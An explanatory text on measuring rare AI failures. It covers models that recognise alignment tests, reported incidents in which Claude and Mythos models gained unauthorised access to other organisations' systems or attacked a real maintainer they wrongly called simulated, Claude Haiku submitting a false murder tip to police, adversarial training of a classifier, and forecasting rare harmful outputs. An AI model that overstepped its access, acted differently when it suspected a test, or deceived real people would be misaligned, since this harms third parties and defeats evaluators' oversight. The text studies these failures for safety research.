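GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that the responses to its actions were fabricated. With a measured rate of $r = 32\%$, the formula allows any value of $u$ from 0 to 100%, so we can learn almost nothing from the measured rate alone about how this model behaves when it takes a situation to be real. Mythos 5 wrote this in less than 10% of its runs, so with $r = 60\%$, $u$ is between about 56% and 67%.

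These limits cover only what a model writes down. In 2% of its runs, Mythos 5 wrote that it might be in an alignment test, meaning a test of whether it behaves as intended. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it said an alignment test 45% of the time, though the question may have prompted that answer. If the model had recognised the test in all of those cases without mentioning it at the time, $u$ could be anything from 27% to 100%.

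The newer Anthropic models attacked much less often but suspected an alignment test much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about this. If a model has 100 clean runs but mentions the test in 90 of them, only ten show how it behaves when it doesn't mention the test, which is far too few to show that failures are rare.

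A model's description of its target as simulated is not enough reason to dismiss an attack. In the July incident, Mythos 5 described the people it was attacking as simulated, and they were real. Järviniemi and colleagues found that its arguments that they were simulated were often poor. For example, it inferred from a file that the maintainer was an AI, but human programmers also use such files with AI coding assistants. They list 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one that they observed favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made it acceptable to continue.

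### Four incidents in 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The testers had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

Anthropic found three of these cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests that might have had internet access. The fourth was among transcripts that this search missed. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found the same four cases, but nothing else as serious.

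Three cases in 141,000 is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in 120 million. Neither figure is a good estimate of how often a model with internet access would break into a system during such a test. In most of the 481 million transcripts, the model probably had no opportunity to do so. Even the smaller set may include many runs in which the model had no internet connection. A useful rate would count only runs in which the failure was possible, and would be reported along with the safeguards that were on.

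The large search is still useful as a check for other serious cases, but it relied on automated filters. The first selected 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed them. The count would leave out any case that either stage missed.

### A false tip to the police

A failure can reach the real world and still do little damage. In July 2026, Anthropic ran an automated test that required Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up and carry out example tasks on random web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for tips. The model used the form to claim it might have information about the case.

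Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the false tip only when Anthropic told them in October. They found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that investigators had never received it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal, and the behaviour as much less severe than that in Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents.

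The instructions prohibited the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". So the model arguably followed its instructions and still did something nobody wanted. A check against those instructions alone might have found no violation, much as a check of TCAS against its specification might have found nothing wrong before the Überlingen collision.

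The simulated attacks in the 100 scenarios reached nobody, but they are more worrying than the false tip that reached a real police website, because a successful attack could affect far more people. Ranking failures only by the harm they have already done would put the tip above 100 simulated attacks, and probably above the July attack on the software project.

### Measuring how long a failure takes to find

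When failures are too rare to count, researchers can measure how hard they are to find. Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety organisation, tried this in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022). A language model continued short pieces of fiction, and a second model, the classifier, had to reject any continuation in which someone got injured. Redwood aimed to avoid even a single failure.

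People wrote passages that described an injury but got past the classifier, sometimes using a software tool that suggested which words to change. The researchers also automatically paraphrased successful passages. They trained the classifier on the results and repeated the process.

After this training, the time people needed to find a failure rose from about 20 minutes to 44 without the tool, and from 13 minutes to 26 with it. The classifier did no worse on ordinary text.

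Doubling the search time roughly doubles the labour cost of exploiting the classifier, but doesn't show how often the classifier would fail on text that nobody wrote to fool it. The project was also still far from its aim, since a person could find a failure in less than an hour.

### From small tests to millions of queries

A developer may test a model on a few thousand prompts before millions of people use it. With that many uses, even a very rare failure is likely to occur. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) gives a way to estimate this risk in advance. It builds on earlier work on rare failures, including Webb and colleagues' method for image classifiers.

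When a model refuses a dangerous request, a yes-or-no test doesn't show whether the model's chance of complying was one in a hundred or one in a billion. The forecasting method therefore estimates this chance, called the elicitation probability $p(x)$, for every test query. For a particular harmful answer, researchers can calculate $p(x)$ from the probabilities the model assigns to each word, even if the answer is far too unlikely to appear in a test.

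The method then looks only at the queries with the highest values. Let $q$ be the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds $p$. For the riskiest queries, the relationship is close to a straight line after a change of scale:

$$\log q \;\approx\; \alpha\,\bigl[-\log(-\log p)\bigr] + \beta.$$

The researchers fit $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to the test queries and extend the line to smaller values of $q$. Setting $q = 1/n$ gives a forecast for the riskiest of $n$ queries.

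Suppose a test uses 1,000 queries, of which the riskiest has an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$ and the tenth-riskiest $10^{-9}$. On the line through these two points, every tenfold increase in the number of queries divides the exponent of the riskiest query's probability by 1.5.

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 (the test) | one in a million |
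| 10,000 | one in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | about 0.2% |
| 1,000,000 | about 1.7% |

A tester who read one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly see no harmful answer. But a million queries would probably include one that produced the harmful answer about once in 60 attempts, and anyone who found that query could repeat it until the harmful answer appeared.

In experiments, such forecasts predicted behaviours including help with dangerous chemistry and attempts to gain power. They covered up to a thousand times as many queries as the researchers had used to make them. Most predictions of the highest risk were within a factor of ten of the measured value. A tenfold error would be large for a common failure, but it is small compared with the difference between one in a million and 1.7%.

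The forecast assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. If users start asking about a subject that the test left out, or an attacker invents a new kind of prompt, the forecast may no longer apply. Extrapolating from KataGo's ordinary games would probably not have predicted its losses to the ring attack. The method is probably also harder to use for long tasks like the institute's exercise, where estimating the elicitation probability for a single starting point could take many runs of many steps each.
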